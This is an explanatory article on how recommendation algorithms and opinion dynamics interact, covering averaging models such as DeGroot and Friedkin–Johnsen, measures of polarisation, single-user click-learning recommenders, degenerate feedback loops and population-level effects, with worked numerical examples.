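# Feedback between recommendation algorithms and opinion formation

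## Opinion models before and after the platform

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that selects which posts, videos or articles a person sees on an online platform. Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they hear from one another. The two subjects are connected because what people see can change their opinions, their opinions affect what they click on, and recommenders use those clicks to choose what to show next. This cycle is called a closed loop.

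For a long time, hardly anyone modelled the whole feedback loop between recommenders and opinions. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe two literatures that each left out half of it. Research on recommenders mostly tried to raise engagement or correct biased ratings, and paid little attention to how recommended content affects opinions over time. Research on opinions mostly studied how people influence each other directly, without accounting for the recommender between them.

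### Opinions as numbers, networks as weights

The models represent an opinion as a number, x. On a scale from −1 to 1, someone who completely rejects the statement that European unification should go further is at −1, a neutral person is at 0, and someone who completely supports it is at 1. Other models use a scale from 0 to 1, with neutral at 0.5. Doubling a value on this scale and subtracting one converts it to the −1 to 1 scale. Real surveys use coarser scales. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) lists yes/no answers, five-point agreement scales and the European Social Survey's scale from 0 to 10 among the formats in use. The choice of scale is largely a matter of convenience, except in models where people behave differently on either side of neutral.

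A social network becomes a table of weights. Each row belongs to a listener, each column to a person heard, and every row adds up to 1. Here Ana knows both Ben and Cora, who do not know each other, and everybody also gives some weight to their own current view:

| Listener | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cora | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

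The model is complete once it has a starting opinion for each person and a rule for updating opinions. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) use these components in *Opinion Dynamics* to write more than a dozen models from physics, sociology and computer science in one notation.

### Averaging, with and without an anchor

The simplest updating rule is the DeGroot model, after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who stated it in general form in 1974. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they hear:

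x_i(next) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(now)

where w_ij is the weight that person i puts on person j. On the scale from 0 to 1, let Ana start at 0.9 and the other two at 0.2. After one round Ana is at 0.43 and the others at 0.55. After two rounds they stand at 0.51 and 0.49, and all three end up at 0.5.

The unweighted average of the starting opinions is only 0.43. The group settles at 0.5 because Ana has three connections, counting the one to herself, while Ben and Cora have two each. Weighting the starting opinions by those counts gives (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.5. Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, give two conditions under which a network of mutual ties always reaches such a consensus. A chain of contacts must connect every pair of people, and it must be impossible to split the population into two groups where everyone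 listens only to members of the other group. Two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion break the second condition, so if they start at 0.2 and 0.8, they swap opinions forever.

Consensus is an awkward prediction, since people who talk to each other for decades go on disagreeing. The psychologist Robert Abelson raised the problem in the 1960s, and *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) follows the attempts to solve it. The most influential answer came from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in 1990. In their model people average, but they never let go of where they started:

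x_i(next) = (1 − a_i) · x_i* + a_i · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(now)

A person's innate opinion x* is the one they would hold without influence from peers or the platform. Their expressed opinion is the one they show after talking with their contacts. Peer susceptibility a measures how far the person moves toward their contacts' opinions. At a = 0 they ignore their contacts, and if a = 1 for everyone, the model reduces to the DeGroot model.

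A two-person example shows the difference. Suppose two people have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, a = 0.5 for both, and each listens only to the other. In the first round both move to 0.5. In the second, their innate opinions pull them apart to 0.35 and 0.65, and in the third, conversation brings them closer, to 0.425 and 0.575. The swings keep shrinking until the opinions settle at 0.4 and 0.6. These values are stable because half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6 is 0.4, and half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4 is 0.6. The gap has shrunk by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, and further conversation will not reduce it.

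In a network of any size, opinions end at (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)x*, where W is the table of weights, A holds the susceptibilities on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. When everyone has the same susceptibility a, each person's final opinion is a weighted sum of innate opinions: their own, then those of their contacts, then those of their contacts' contacts, with each further step counting less by a factor of a. In the pair above, each person ends with two thirds of their own innate opinion and one third of the other's. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, note that opinions in a connected network always settle if at least one person has a susceptibility below 1. If only one person has such an anchor, everyone else drifts to that person's innate opinion, so lasting disagreement requires at least two people anchored to different innate opinions.

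*Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) points out that two rules go by the name Friedkin–Johnsen and that authors treat them as interchangeable, so readers who compare papers should check which rule each paper uses. One rule lets people give weight to their own current opinion, while the other, which the example follows, does not. If the two people in the example instead split the conversational half of their update equally between their own current view and the other's, they would settle at 0.35 and 0.65.

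Bounded confidence models explain lasting disagreement without anchoring anyone to a fixed opinion. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch and Hegselmann–Krause models, which *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) surveys, people average their opinions only with those whose opinions are within a certain distance of their own. If that distance is small, the population splits into separate clusters.

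All these rules average existing opinions, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. To explain growing extremity on a platform, a model therefore needs either recommended items at the ends of the scale or a different assumption about how people respond to messages. Starnini and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under distancing, people move away from a message they dislike. Under directional updating, a message on the positive side of neutral makes the listener more positive, even if the listener was already more positive than the message.

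It is hard to tell from data which rule people follow. Someone at −0.5 who hears a message at 0.5 and moves to −0.3 could be averaging or updating directionally. Davidson and Ye cite a substantial body of empirical work supporting the Friedkin–Johnsen model. This makes the model a good starting point, but it gives less reason to trust the model for feeds, where most of what people read comes from strangers.

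### What a recommender does

A recommender repeatedly predicts how a person would respond to each available item, ranks the items by those predictions, records what the person does with the items shown, and updates its predictions. It records explicit signals, such as likes, and implicit ones, such as how long a video played. Davidson and Ye describe two classic ways of making the prediction. Content-based filtering finds items similar to those the person engaged with before. Collaborative filtering predicts that people with similar histories will want similar things, so one person's clicks affect what another person sees.

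X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), so the feed is unusually well documented. According to X, the system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

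The weights can determine which post ranks first. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has 4% and 3%. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, B ranks first, with a score of 0.34 to A's 0.20. If a reply counts only twice as much, A ranks first, with 0.12 to B's 0.10. Platforms revise these weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which examined an earlier release of the code, found that the company had already changed the published file once since releasing it. A prediction that the user would reject a post, for example by marking it "not interested", also carried a high weight.

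Such a score has no term for the user's opinion, so anyone modeling the loop has to add a link between the two. One option is to assume that people click more readily on items close to their own position. Wu and colleagues simplify by letting the platform observe expressed opinions directly. Both assumptions keep the mathematics manageable but make the platform's data cleaner than they are in reality, where a click may mean agreement, curiosity or irritation.

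### Why a fixed source is not enough

Modellers considered the media before feeds existed. In Michael Taylor's 1968 model, people average their opinions with each other's and with those of outside sources whose positions never change. According to Wu and colleagues, most later work on platforms kept roughly that structure, treating the platform as "static or exogenous", meaning set from outside. Some models add the platform to the network as another node, while others let it alter the weights between people.

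Models that treat a platform as a fixed source of opinion miss the effect of its learning from users. Wu and colleagues give each person a platform susceptibility b. The opinion a person brings to a round of conversation is (1 − b) times their innate opinion plus b times the platform's prediction of their opinion. Suppose someone has an innate opinion of 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, b = 0.5 and no contacts. A fixed source at 0.5 moves this person to 0.65 and keeps them there. A platform that learns also starts at 0.5 and moves the person to 0.65, but it then predicts 0.65, which moves them to 0.725. Its next prediction is 0.725, which moves them to 0.7625. The person's opinion eventually converges to 0.8, so the learning platform causes none of the permanent 0.15 shift that a fixed-source model would predict.

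In this case the loop undoes the platform's influence. But the same process can also carry an opinion away from its starting point if the platform learns that items at the end of the scale attract clicks and those items move the user's opinion further in that direction.

In the two-person example, the platform would observe 0.4 and 0.6, never 0.2 and 0.8. A prediction of 0.4 for the first person would be perfectly accurate but would still include the second person's influence. Retraining, which means fitting the model again on new data and deploying it, then exposes the first person to that influence again through a prediction about themselves.

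### Influence and manipulation

Every platform in these models influences its users, meaning their opinions would have been different without it. Manipulation is narrower, and a workable test for it is based on why the system selects an item. A recommender manipulates if it favours certain items because of the change they produce in the user, and the change serves an end that the user has not accepted. By this test, an app that openly steers people toward quitting smoking at their own request does not manipulate them, even though it changes their minds on purpose. Neither does a platform that only tries to predict well, however much its predictions change people's opinions. Wu and colleagues draw a related distinction between a platform that reports its best prediction and one that deliberately departs from it to shift opinions.

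The hard cases lie in between. A system trained to maximise clicks over a year may come to favour items that make users easier to please, although nobody at the company intended this. Formal accounts of manipulation are attempts to settle whether "because" covers such a system.

### What counts as polarisation

Claims that recommenders polarise people are difficult to compare because studies use "polarisation" to mean at least four things. Extremity is how far opinions are from the neutral point. Spread is how far opinions are from one another, usually measured as a variance or standard deviation. Clustering is the degree to which people fall into separate camps. Hostility is how much members of one group dislike the other.

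Extremity, spread and clustering need not rise and fall together, even in a group of six people. The table uses the scale from −1 to 1. Extremity is the average distance from zero, spread is the standard deviation, and clustering is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which reaches its maximum of 1 when everyone holds one of two opinions. The second and third rows are an example from Musco and colleagues.

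| Opinions of six people | Extremity | Spread | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | undefined |
| −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Three at −0.5, three at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The unanimous group is the most extreme and the least divided. The evenly spaced group has the widest spread but no camps. As a rule of thumb, Starnini and colleagues suggest calling a population polarised if its opinions are more dispersed than they would be if spread evenly over the whole scale, which means a standard deviation above about 0.58. By that rule, the last group falls on the side of consensus, even though it is split cleanly in half.

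Whether a model appears to produce polarisation can depend on the measure used. In the DeGroot model, the variance of opinions eventually falls to zero, so many researchers have concluded that simple averaging cannot produce polarisation. Musco and colleagues argue that the measure may be at fault. They study measures that capture the pattern of disagreement but ignore its overall scale. As opinions converge, the small remaining differences come to follow the network's structure, so neighbours are increasingly on the same side of the average. In simulations on Facebook friendship networks from two universities, and on artificial networks, the share of a person's contacts on their own side rose while the standard deviation of opinions fell.

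They have a point about perception, since people judge division partly by whether their friends agree with them. But a measure that ignores scale would rate a population split between 0.499 and 0.501 as polarised as one split between 0 and 1. When the pair moved from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.6, their spread fell by two thirds but their clustering score did not change.

Real populations show the same independence. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, placed 2.13 million people in 155 countries on common scales and found that a country's rank on spread, bimodality or alignment barely predicts its rank on the other two. Alignment is how well a person's views on one issue predict their views on another, so a model with a single opinion per person cannot represent it. It is also rarer than the American case suggests. The correlation between social and economic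 positions is 0.54 in the United States, but the median is 0.01 across the 96 countries where they could test it. Studies also define these terms differently. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation study of European countries, uses "spread" only for the distance between the two most extreme opinions and calls the standard deviation "dispersion".

Hostility, which political scientists call affective polarisation, concerns feelings about groups and can grow even when no one's opinions change. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models have no variable for it, so a survey that finds partisans like each other less neither confirms nor refutes what those models predict about opinions.

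## One user and a recommender that learns from clicks

The smallest closed loop has one user, one issue and a recommender that counts clicks. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019) modelled such a loop in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, using a news aggregator as their example and keeping the model simple enough to solve largely by hand. In their model, a few early clicks can determine which side of the issue the user ends up on, and the recommender gets more clicks the further it moves the user's opinion. Newer work, such as *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), still uses this model as its baseline.

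### The rules

The user's opinion x lies on the scale from −1 to 1. Every article takes one of two positions, +1 or −1, for instance for or against more immigration. After each recommendation the opinion becomes

x(next) = p · x0 + m · x(now) + r · item

where x0 is the starting opinion, which also serves as the innate opinion. The weights p, m and r on starting opinion, current opinion and recommended item add up to 1. This is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with the feed in place of the user's contacts.

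Take a user who leans slightly one way, with x0 = 0.3, p = 0.15, m = 0.70 and r = 0.15. A first item at +1 moves this user to 0.045 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.405, while one at −1 moves them to 0.105.

The opinion changes whether or not the user clicks, because Rossi and colleagues assume that the headline alone has an effect. A click only gives the recommender information. Its probability is

chance of a click = ½ + ½ · x · item

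so the user at 0.3 clicks on 65% of +1 items and 35% of −1 items. A neutral user clicks on half of everything, and a user at 1 clicks on every +1 item and no −1 item. The rule represents confirmation bias, people's preference for material that agrees with them.

The recommender has no information about opinions. For each position, it records how many items it has shown and how many the user clicked. It starts by showing each position once, in random order. After that, it usually shows the position with the higher click rate, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it shows the other one. If the rates are equal, it picks at random. Rossi and colleagues compare the user to a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers and unknown payouts. Here, though, showing an item for one position changes how likely the user is to click on items for either position.

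### Two long-run opinions

Suppose +1 has the better record and keeps it. The recommender then shows +1 with probability 1−ε and −1 with probability ε, so the average item is 1−2ε. On average, the opinion stops drifting at the value that the update leaves unchanged:

x = p · x0 + m · x + r · (1−2ε)

Because 1−m equals p+r, this gives x = (p·x0 + r(1−2ε)) / (p+r). If −1 leads instead, the sign of the second term changes. The two long-run opinions are therefore

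x = (p·x0 ± r(1−2ε)) / (p+r)

With ε = 0.05, the opinion of the user in the example moves to (0.045 + 0.135)/0.30 = 0.60 if +1 leads and to (0.045 − 0.135)/0.30 = −0.30 if −1 leads. With random recommendations (ε = 0.5), the same user's opinion would move to 0.15.

The weight on current opinion, m, affects only how fast the opinion approaches its long-run average of 0.60. At m = 0.70, each item closes 30% of the remaining gap on average, so ten items close about 97% of it. The opinion then keeps fluctuating around 0.60. A long streak of +1 items raises it to about 0.65, and a single −1 item then lowers it to 0.35.

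At an opinion of 0.60, the user clicks on 80% of +1 items and 20% of −1 items, so the overall click rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. At −0.30, the user clicks on 65% of −1 items and 35% of +1 items, and the overall rate is about 0.64. Random recommendations have a click rate of 0.50.

The derivation assumes that the leading position never loses its lead, and Rossi and colleagues list properly justifying this step as an open problem. Their simulations support it well. They ran the model 1,000 times from each of 21 starting opinions, and the runs fell into two clusters around the predicted values.

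Extremity is a better word for this effect than polarisation, the term Rossi and colleagues use, because one person cannot split into camps. In most of their runs, the user's opinion ended further from neutral than it began. This need not happen. The user in the example goes from 0.3 to −0.30, changing sides without becoming more extreme. Users who start beyond 0.9 and stay on the same side become milder, because one item in twenty opposes their view.

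The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. Compared with random recommendations, the recommender shifts the user's opinion by 0.45 in either direction. But random recommendations also shift the user's opinion, pulling it from 0.3 toward neutral because the items average out to zero. Measured from the user's starting opinion, the recommender's shifts are +0.30 and −0.60.

### How early chance picks the outcome

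The first two items already favour one side. If +1 comes first, the user clicks on it with probability 0.65. That click moves the user to 0.405, where the probability of clicking on the −1 item is 0.30. Across both possible orders, +1 leads after two items in 41% of cases and −1 in 13%. In the other 46% the two positions are tied, and the next item is equally likely to come from either side.

An early lead tends to last because the user's opinion shifts before the recommender retests the alternative. If −1 leads, the recommender shows +1 only once in every twenty items on average, while ten −1 items in a row are enough to move the user's opinion to about −0.33. By the second trial of +1, the chance of a click has fallen from 65% to about a third. Even if the user clicks, the recorded click rate for +1 rises only to one in two. The record correctly shows that the user prefers −1, but the recommender's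 earlier choices produced that preference.

A lead can still change hands. Rossi and colleagues show one run in which −1 dominates the opening phase before +1 takes over.

The recommender can also get stuck in the outcome that brings fewer clicks. On the −1 path it gets 0.64 clicks per item, although it would get 0.77 from the same user on the +1 path. Occasionally showing a +1 item does not reveal this, because the user's opinion is still about −0.30 when the item appears. To reach the higher rate, the recommender would have to show +1 items many times in a row and get fewer clicks until the opinion had moved.

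Some users can reach only one of the two outcomes. When −1 leads, it keeps the better record only if the resulting user prefers −1, so the long-run opinion must be below zero. That requires x0 < (r/p)(1−2ε). The same reasoning for +1 requires x0 > −(r/p)(1−2ε). Both outcomes are therefore possible for any starting opinion between these two bounds, which are −0.9 and 0.9 in the example.

The range is narrower for users with stronger anchors. With p = 0.20 and r = 0.10, it runs from −0.45 to 0.45, and simulations by Rossi and colleagues with these weights matched it closely. The possible outcomes are not always equally likely. A neutral user moves in each direction about half the time, but for a user at 0.33, the share of runs that ended with a +1 majority varied from about half to all of them across 116 combinations of weights.

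### Why clicks and distortion rise together

A neutral user is of little use to this recommender, since they click on half the items whatever it shows. Personalisation pays only when the user leans one way, and it pays more the further they lean. Rossi and colleagues express the gain in clicks over random recommendations as the sum of two terms:

gain = ± ½ · p/(p+r) · x0 · (1−2ε) + ½ · r/(p+r) · (1−2ε)²

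The first term, the value of matching, is what the recommender would gain by favouring one position if the user stayed at 0.15, where random recommendations would leave them. The second term is the gain from moving the user's opinion. On the +1 path the terms are 0.0675 and 0.2025, so three quarters of the extra clicks come from the change in opinion. On the −1 path the matching term is negative because the recommender favours the side the user originally leaned against, but the gain from changing the user's opinion outweighs this loss.

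The recommender's rule compares two click records and does not refer to the user's opinion or its future value. The recommender therefore influences the user without manipulating them.

More exploration reduces both the distortion and the clicks. The table applies the formulas to the same user:

| Exploration rate ε | Opinion if +1 leads | Clicks if +1 leads | Opinion if −1 leads | Clicks if −1 leads |
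|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 | −0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The first reductions in distortion lose the most clicks. For a neutral user, the gain in clicks is proportional to the square of the distortion, so a platform that halves the distortion loses three quarters of its extra clicks. The trade-off between clicks and distortion depends only on the user's weights and starting opinion, so changing ε moves the platform along the trade-off curve without changing the curve itself.

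Davidson and Ye found a similar trade-off in simulations with 500 users and 21 possible stances, but only for a population that started near neutral. As they reduced exploration, engagement, spread and extremity all rose. With little exploration, the average squared opinion rose by 69%. In a population that began in two camps, spread and extremity fell slightly.

The trade-off may also be less strict over longer periods. The user in this model never gets bored and never leaves, so variety can only reduce clicks. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue that a more balanced feed may sustain users' satisfaction and improve the platform's results over time. Frasca is an author of both papers. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that users can grow dissatisfied, and the click model has no variable for that.

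### Degenerate feedback loops

A few months earlier, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) described a harsher version of the problem in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They gave the user a separate level of interest in each item, with no upper or lower limit. In their simulations, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and ignoring a recommended item lowers it. They call interest degenerate if it is certain to move arbitrarily far from its starting level, weakly if it may come back in between and strongly if it moves away permanently.

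Their conditions for strong degeneracy are mild. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and there must be some random variation. Above some level, interest must rise on average by at least a fixed amount each time the item appears, and below some level it must fall in the same way. If the recommender then keeps showing an item forever, the user ends up either obsessed with it or averse to it.

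In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the anchor p prevents this outcome. If p is set to zero in the example, the starting opinion no longer matters and the user's opinion ends at 0.9 or −0.9, the most extreme values the mix of items allows.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a set of 100. The user's interests drifted under all five, fastest under those with perfect information and by far the slowest under one that chose at random. Surprisingly, adding a little noise to a recommender that had access to the user's current interests sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it originally favoured. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again.

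In the model of Rossi and colleagues, more randomness always means less distortion, because with two items there is nothing of this kind to discover. That result may not carry over to a platform with millions of items.

### Items only at the two ends

Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that the model is hard to validate, because real platforms are far more complex and good data on the whole feedback loop are scarce. Its conclusions therefore depend heavily on its assumptions, probably most of all on the restriction to items at −1 and +1. They defend this restriction by pointing to partisan news outlets, which slant stories to suit their readers.

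When every item is at −1 or +1, the click rule fits two different theories of what people click on. People may prefer the item closest to their own opinion, or they may prefer the strongest item on their own side. The rule fits both because ½ + ½ · x · item then equals one minus half the distance between the opinion x and the item.

The theories make different predictions once a user at 0.3 can also be shown an item at 0.3. By the distance formula, the user is certain to click on this item, compared with a 65% chance for the item at +1, so a recommender that learns from clicks would leave the opinion where it is. By the product formula, the chance for the milder item is only about 55%, so the user is still more likely to click on the +1 item, and the recommender pushes the opinion outward as before. The two-item model cannot be used to determine which of these would happen.

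Davidson and Ye varied the number of stances on the same scale from −1 to 1. With only two stances, one at each end, users liked more than 90% of what they saw and their opinions moved strongly toward the extremes. When a neutral item was added, it went viral and opinions gathered around it instead. Spread and extremity fell with three to nine stances, and opinions barely moved with eleven or more.

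This result doesn't necessarily refute the two-item model, because the recommender had changed too. Half of each item's score came from its popularity with all users, a signal that cannot exist when there is only one user. When Davidson and Ye kept eleven stances and gave popularity less than half the weight, spread and extremity rose again. Their users also watch strong content on their own side for longest, as in the second theory. A wide choice of items evidently doesn't prevent these increases when the recommender personalises heavily and users respond more to stronger material. In models with a continuous range of content and a whole population, individual opinions can move while the overall distribution stays the same.

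### What an ignored item does

Rossi and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that headlines influence a user who does not click. Research on persuasion suggests that people often change their minds based on very little information. The assumption also isolates the recommender's effect, since a user who absorbs every headline would form a balanced opinion from a balanced feed. They add that the assumption is conservative, because influence from clicked articles alone could only increase the bias.

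That depends on what happens after the user ignores an item. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), items affect the user's opinion only when clicked. After ignoring an item, the user averages their starting and current opinions in the proportions p to m, and so drifts back toward x0. If this rule replaces the headline assumption in the running example and the click probabilities stay the same, the average opinion settles at about 0.58 when +1 leads and about −0.11 when −1 leads. Under random recommendations it stays at 0.30. The outcome on the user's own side hardly changes, but the user moves much less far onto the other side, so the headline assumption is not conservative here.

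Mollabagher and Naghizadeh focus on users who limit their clicks. In their example, with p = 0.25, m = 0.20 and r = 0.55, a user's opinion starts at −1 and the platform keeps recommending +1. A user who always clicks ends at about 0.38. A user who clicks less whenever their opinion has drifted more than 0.1 from its starting point can keep it within that distance at each periodic check, though it may drift further between checks. This is demanding, because the user has to remember what they originally thought and notice that it has changed.

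The model also gives every item the same weight r, however far it is from the user's opinion. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, let the influence of an item fade with distance. In their model the item's contribution to the next opinion is

item · exp(−s · (item − x)²)

where s measures how quickly a person discounts distant items. With s = 4, constant exposure to an item at 0.7 eventually brings a single person to 0.7 from any starting opinion. A stronger item, at 0.9, does worse: anyone who starts below about 0.55 ends near 0.05. The change occurs once the item passes 0.78.

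In this kind of backfiring, the message fails to persuade the person but does not move them to the opposite side. The effect is partly an artefact of the formula, in which a rejected item contributes a value close to zero. Because zero is the neutral opinion, ignoring an extreme message makes a person more moderate. It would be more natural for a rejected message to leave the opinion unchanged.

Fading influence is still a serious problem for the two-outcome result. With s = 4, a −1 item shown to the user at 0.3 would keep about a thousandth of its force, and a +1 item about a seventh. Under either change to the rules, the −0.30 outcome is more fragile than the 0.60 outcome. The claim that recommenders push people further in the direction they already lean is better supported than the claim that early chance can move them to the other side.

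### Other people and other issues

The model does not include the influence of friends, which Rossi and colleagues regard as a main limitation. They cite studies of Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did.

Contacts could reduce the recommender's effect on the user. Suppose the user in the example shifts a weight of 0.15 from their current opinion to friends whose opinion stays at 0.3, the user's own starting point. Because the friends hold the user's starting opinion, this in effect doubles p to 0.30. The two long-run opinions become 0.50 and −0.10, and the range of starting opinions that can go either way shrinks to between −0.45 and 0.45. This protection depends on the friends' opinion staying fixed, but if they use the same platform, its recommendations will move them too.

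Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend the model to connected users with opinions on several related topics. Their recommender uses a known model of how opinions evolve instead of learning by trial and error. It chooses items to maximise engagement over time, minus penalties for extreme opinions, for departures from what users would think without it, and for excessive exposure. As in the click rule, engagement is the product of opinion and item.

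Rewarding engagement too heavily makes this system unstable, as the case of one user and one topic shows. If engagement has weight 2 and exposure has weight 1, an item adds 2 · x · item − item² to the platform's objective, where x is the user's opinion. The best item then equals x and adds x². If the penalties on opinions total less than x², the platform gains more the further the opinion moves from neutral. In general, Mariano and Frasca show that the objective is well behaved if the combined weight of those penalties exceeds the square of the engagement weight divided by four times the exposure weight. Otherwise, opinions may grow without limit, or there may be no best policy. Opinions in their model have no endpoints, so unlimited growth measures the platform's incentive and should not be taken as a forecast of anyone's views.

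## Many users at once: individual shifts and population totals

The click model of Rossi and colleagues describes one person, so it cannot show how public opinion as a whole changes. A recommender could move a thousand people one way and a thousand the other without changing the totals. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, extended the model to a population to find out when this happens.

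In a summary with the same title, Pagan and Lanzetti (2024) give the extreme example of a population whose opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and then all reverse sign. Opinions move by an average of 1, half the length of the scale, but their distribution does not change.

### From two items to a continuous range

Opinions update as in the single-user model, and all users share the same weights, p on the starting opinion, m on the current opinion and r on the recommended item. Opinions and items can now take any value on a scale without endpoints. Users respond more strongly the closer an item is to their opinion, and the platform observes only the strength of the response.

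The recommender first shows each user a random item. It then repeats the item that has received the strongest response from that user so far, except that every T steps it tries a new random item, so a large T means little exploration.

Each trial can succeed or fail, so the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. Lanzetti and colleagues solve the two extreme cases, in which the recommender never explores after the first item or explores at every step, and simulate the rest.

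### One item forever

Without later exploration, a user receives the same item at every step. The opinion again settles where the update leaves it unchanged:

x = A · x0 + (1 − A) · item, where A = p/(p+r)

A is the share of the final opinion that comes from the starting opinion. With p = r = 0.15, as for the user in the previous section, A is one half. A user who starts at 0.3 ends at 0.6 if the first item they receive is at 0.9, and at −0.1 if it is at −0.5.

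Now suppose that starting opinions and items both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first item is random, so it is unrelated to the user's opinion, and the variances simply add:

variance of final opinions = (A² + (1 − A)²) · σ²

Each user moves by (1 − A) times the difference between the item and their starting opinion. The difference between two independent draws has variance 2σ², so

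average squared individual shift = 2 · (1 − A)² · σ²

As the anchor vanishes and A approaches 0, the variance of final opinions approaches its original value, σ², while the average squared shift approaches 2σ². In the limit, each person adopts the position of a random item. Because the items are distributed like the original opinions, the population totals look unchanged.

The table gives results for several values of A, with spread and shift in units of σ. The typical shift is the square root of the average squared shift.

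| Share A from starting opinion | Spread of final opinions | Typical individual shift | Users who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 50% |

The rows for 0.75 and 0.25 have the same spread, although people in the 0.25 row moved three times as far. So the problem of inferring individual change from totals arises even when the anchor is present.

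The stable totals depend on a stock of items that mirrors the public. If the items lean to one side, the population's average moves a fraction 1 − A of the way toward them. Lanzetti and colleagues show a similar shift in a simulation with exploration every five steps. Its 5,000 users start evenly spread between 0 and 2, and the items centre on 0. The whole distribution moved toward the items, and most users ended lower than they began.

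It is also odd to call this case a closed loop, because a recommender that never explores doesn't use any of the responses it gets. The result therefore describes people who are shown a random selection of content that never changes. Whether it also holds for a system that learns depends on what exploration does.

### What exploration changes

A user with no anchor (p = 0) drifts all the way to the item. After T − 1 steps, only a fraction m^(T−1) of the original distance remains, which for m = 0.7 is 24% if T = 5 and about 0.1% if T = 20. A new item replaces the current one only if it is closer to the user, and by then hardly any item is. The recommender therefore almost always keeps the first item, even though it was arbitrary. This is why the no-exploration result remains a good approximation for quite small T, particularly when m is small.

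Anchored users' opinions stop short of the item they receive, so another item can be a better match. Suppose a user starts at 0, first receives an item at 1 and has A = 0.5. The user settles at 0.5, so a new item must land between 0 and 1 to replace the first. Any such item is closer to the starting opinion than the one it replaces, and the same holds for every A above zero once the user has settled. Successful exploration therefore partly undoes the initial shift for anchored users.

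If the recommender explores at every step, users average over many random items instead of seeing only one. This multiplies the items' contribution to the variance by (1 − m)/(1 + m). With p = 0, m = 0.8 and the same bell curves as before, the standard deviation of opinions falls to a third of its original value, and the average squared shift is 1.11σ² instead of 2σ². Individuals move less than under the recommender that never explores, but the population changes far more visibly.

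The shape of the opinion distribution changes too. In one simulation with p = 0 and m = 0.8, items were clustered around −1 and 1, and the recommender explored every third step. The final opinions formed a single peak. Without exploration, the same items would have split the population into two groups, since each user would have ended at the position of their first item.

Lanzetti and colleagues then varied the weights, and T from 1 to 21. They measured individual change as the average distance between a user's first and last opinion. For the population, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement needed to turn the initial distribution into the final one. With p = 0, individual change was largest where population change was smallest. This pattern weakened at p = 0.1 and disappeared at p = 0.2. They scaled each measure to its own maximum, so the comparison shows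 where each effect peaks but not how large it is.

Much therefore depends on how firmly people are anchored. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* tested whether people update their views lastingly or have settled dispositions, using 183 items from the American General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. The answers fitted settled dispositions somewhat better. That makes p = 0 look like a limiting case, at least for the attitudes that surveys ask about.

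Exploration is harder to measure on real platforms. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou, 2024) presents a way to label the videos in a real user's timeline as exploration or as exploitation of known interests. These labels could supply realistic values for this part of the model.

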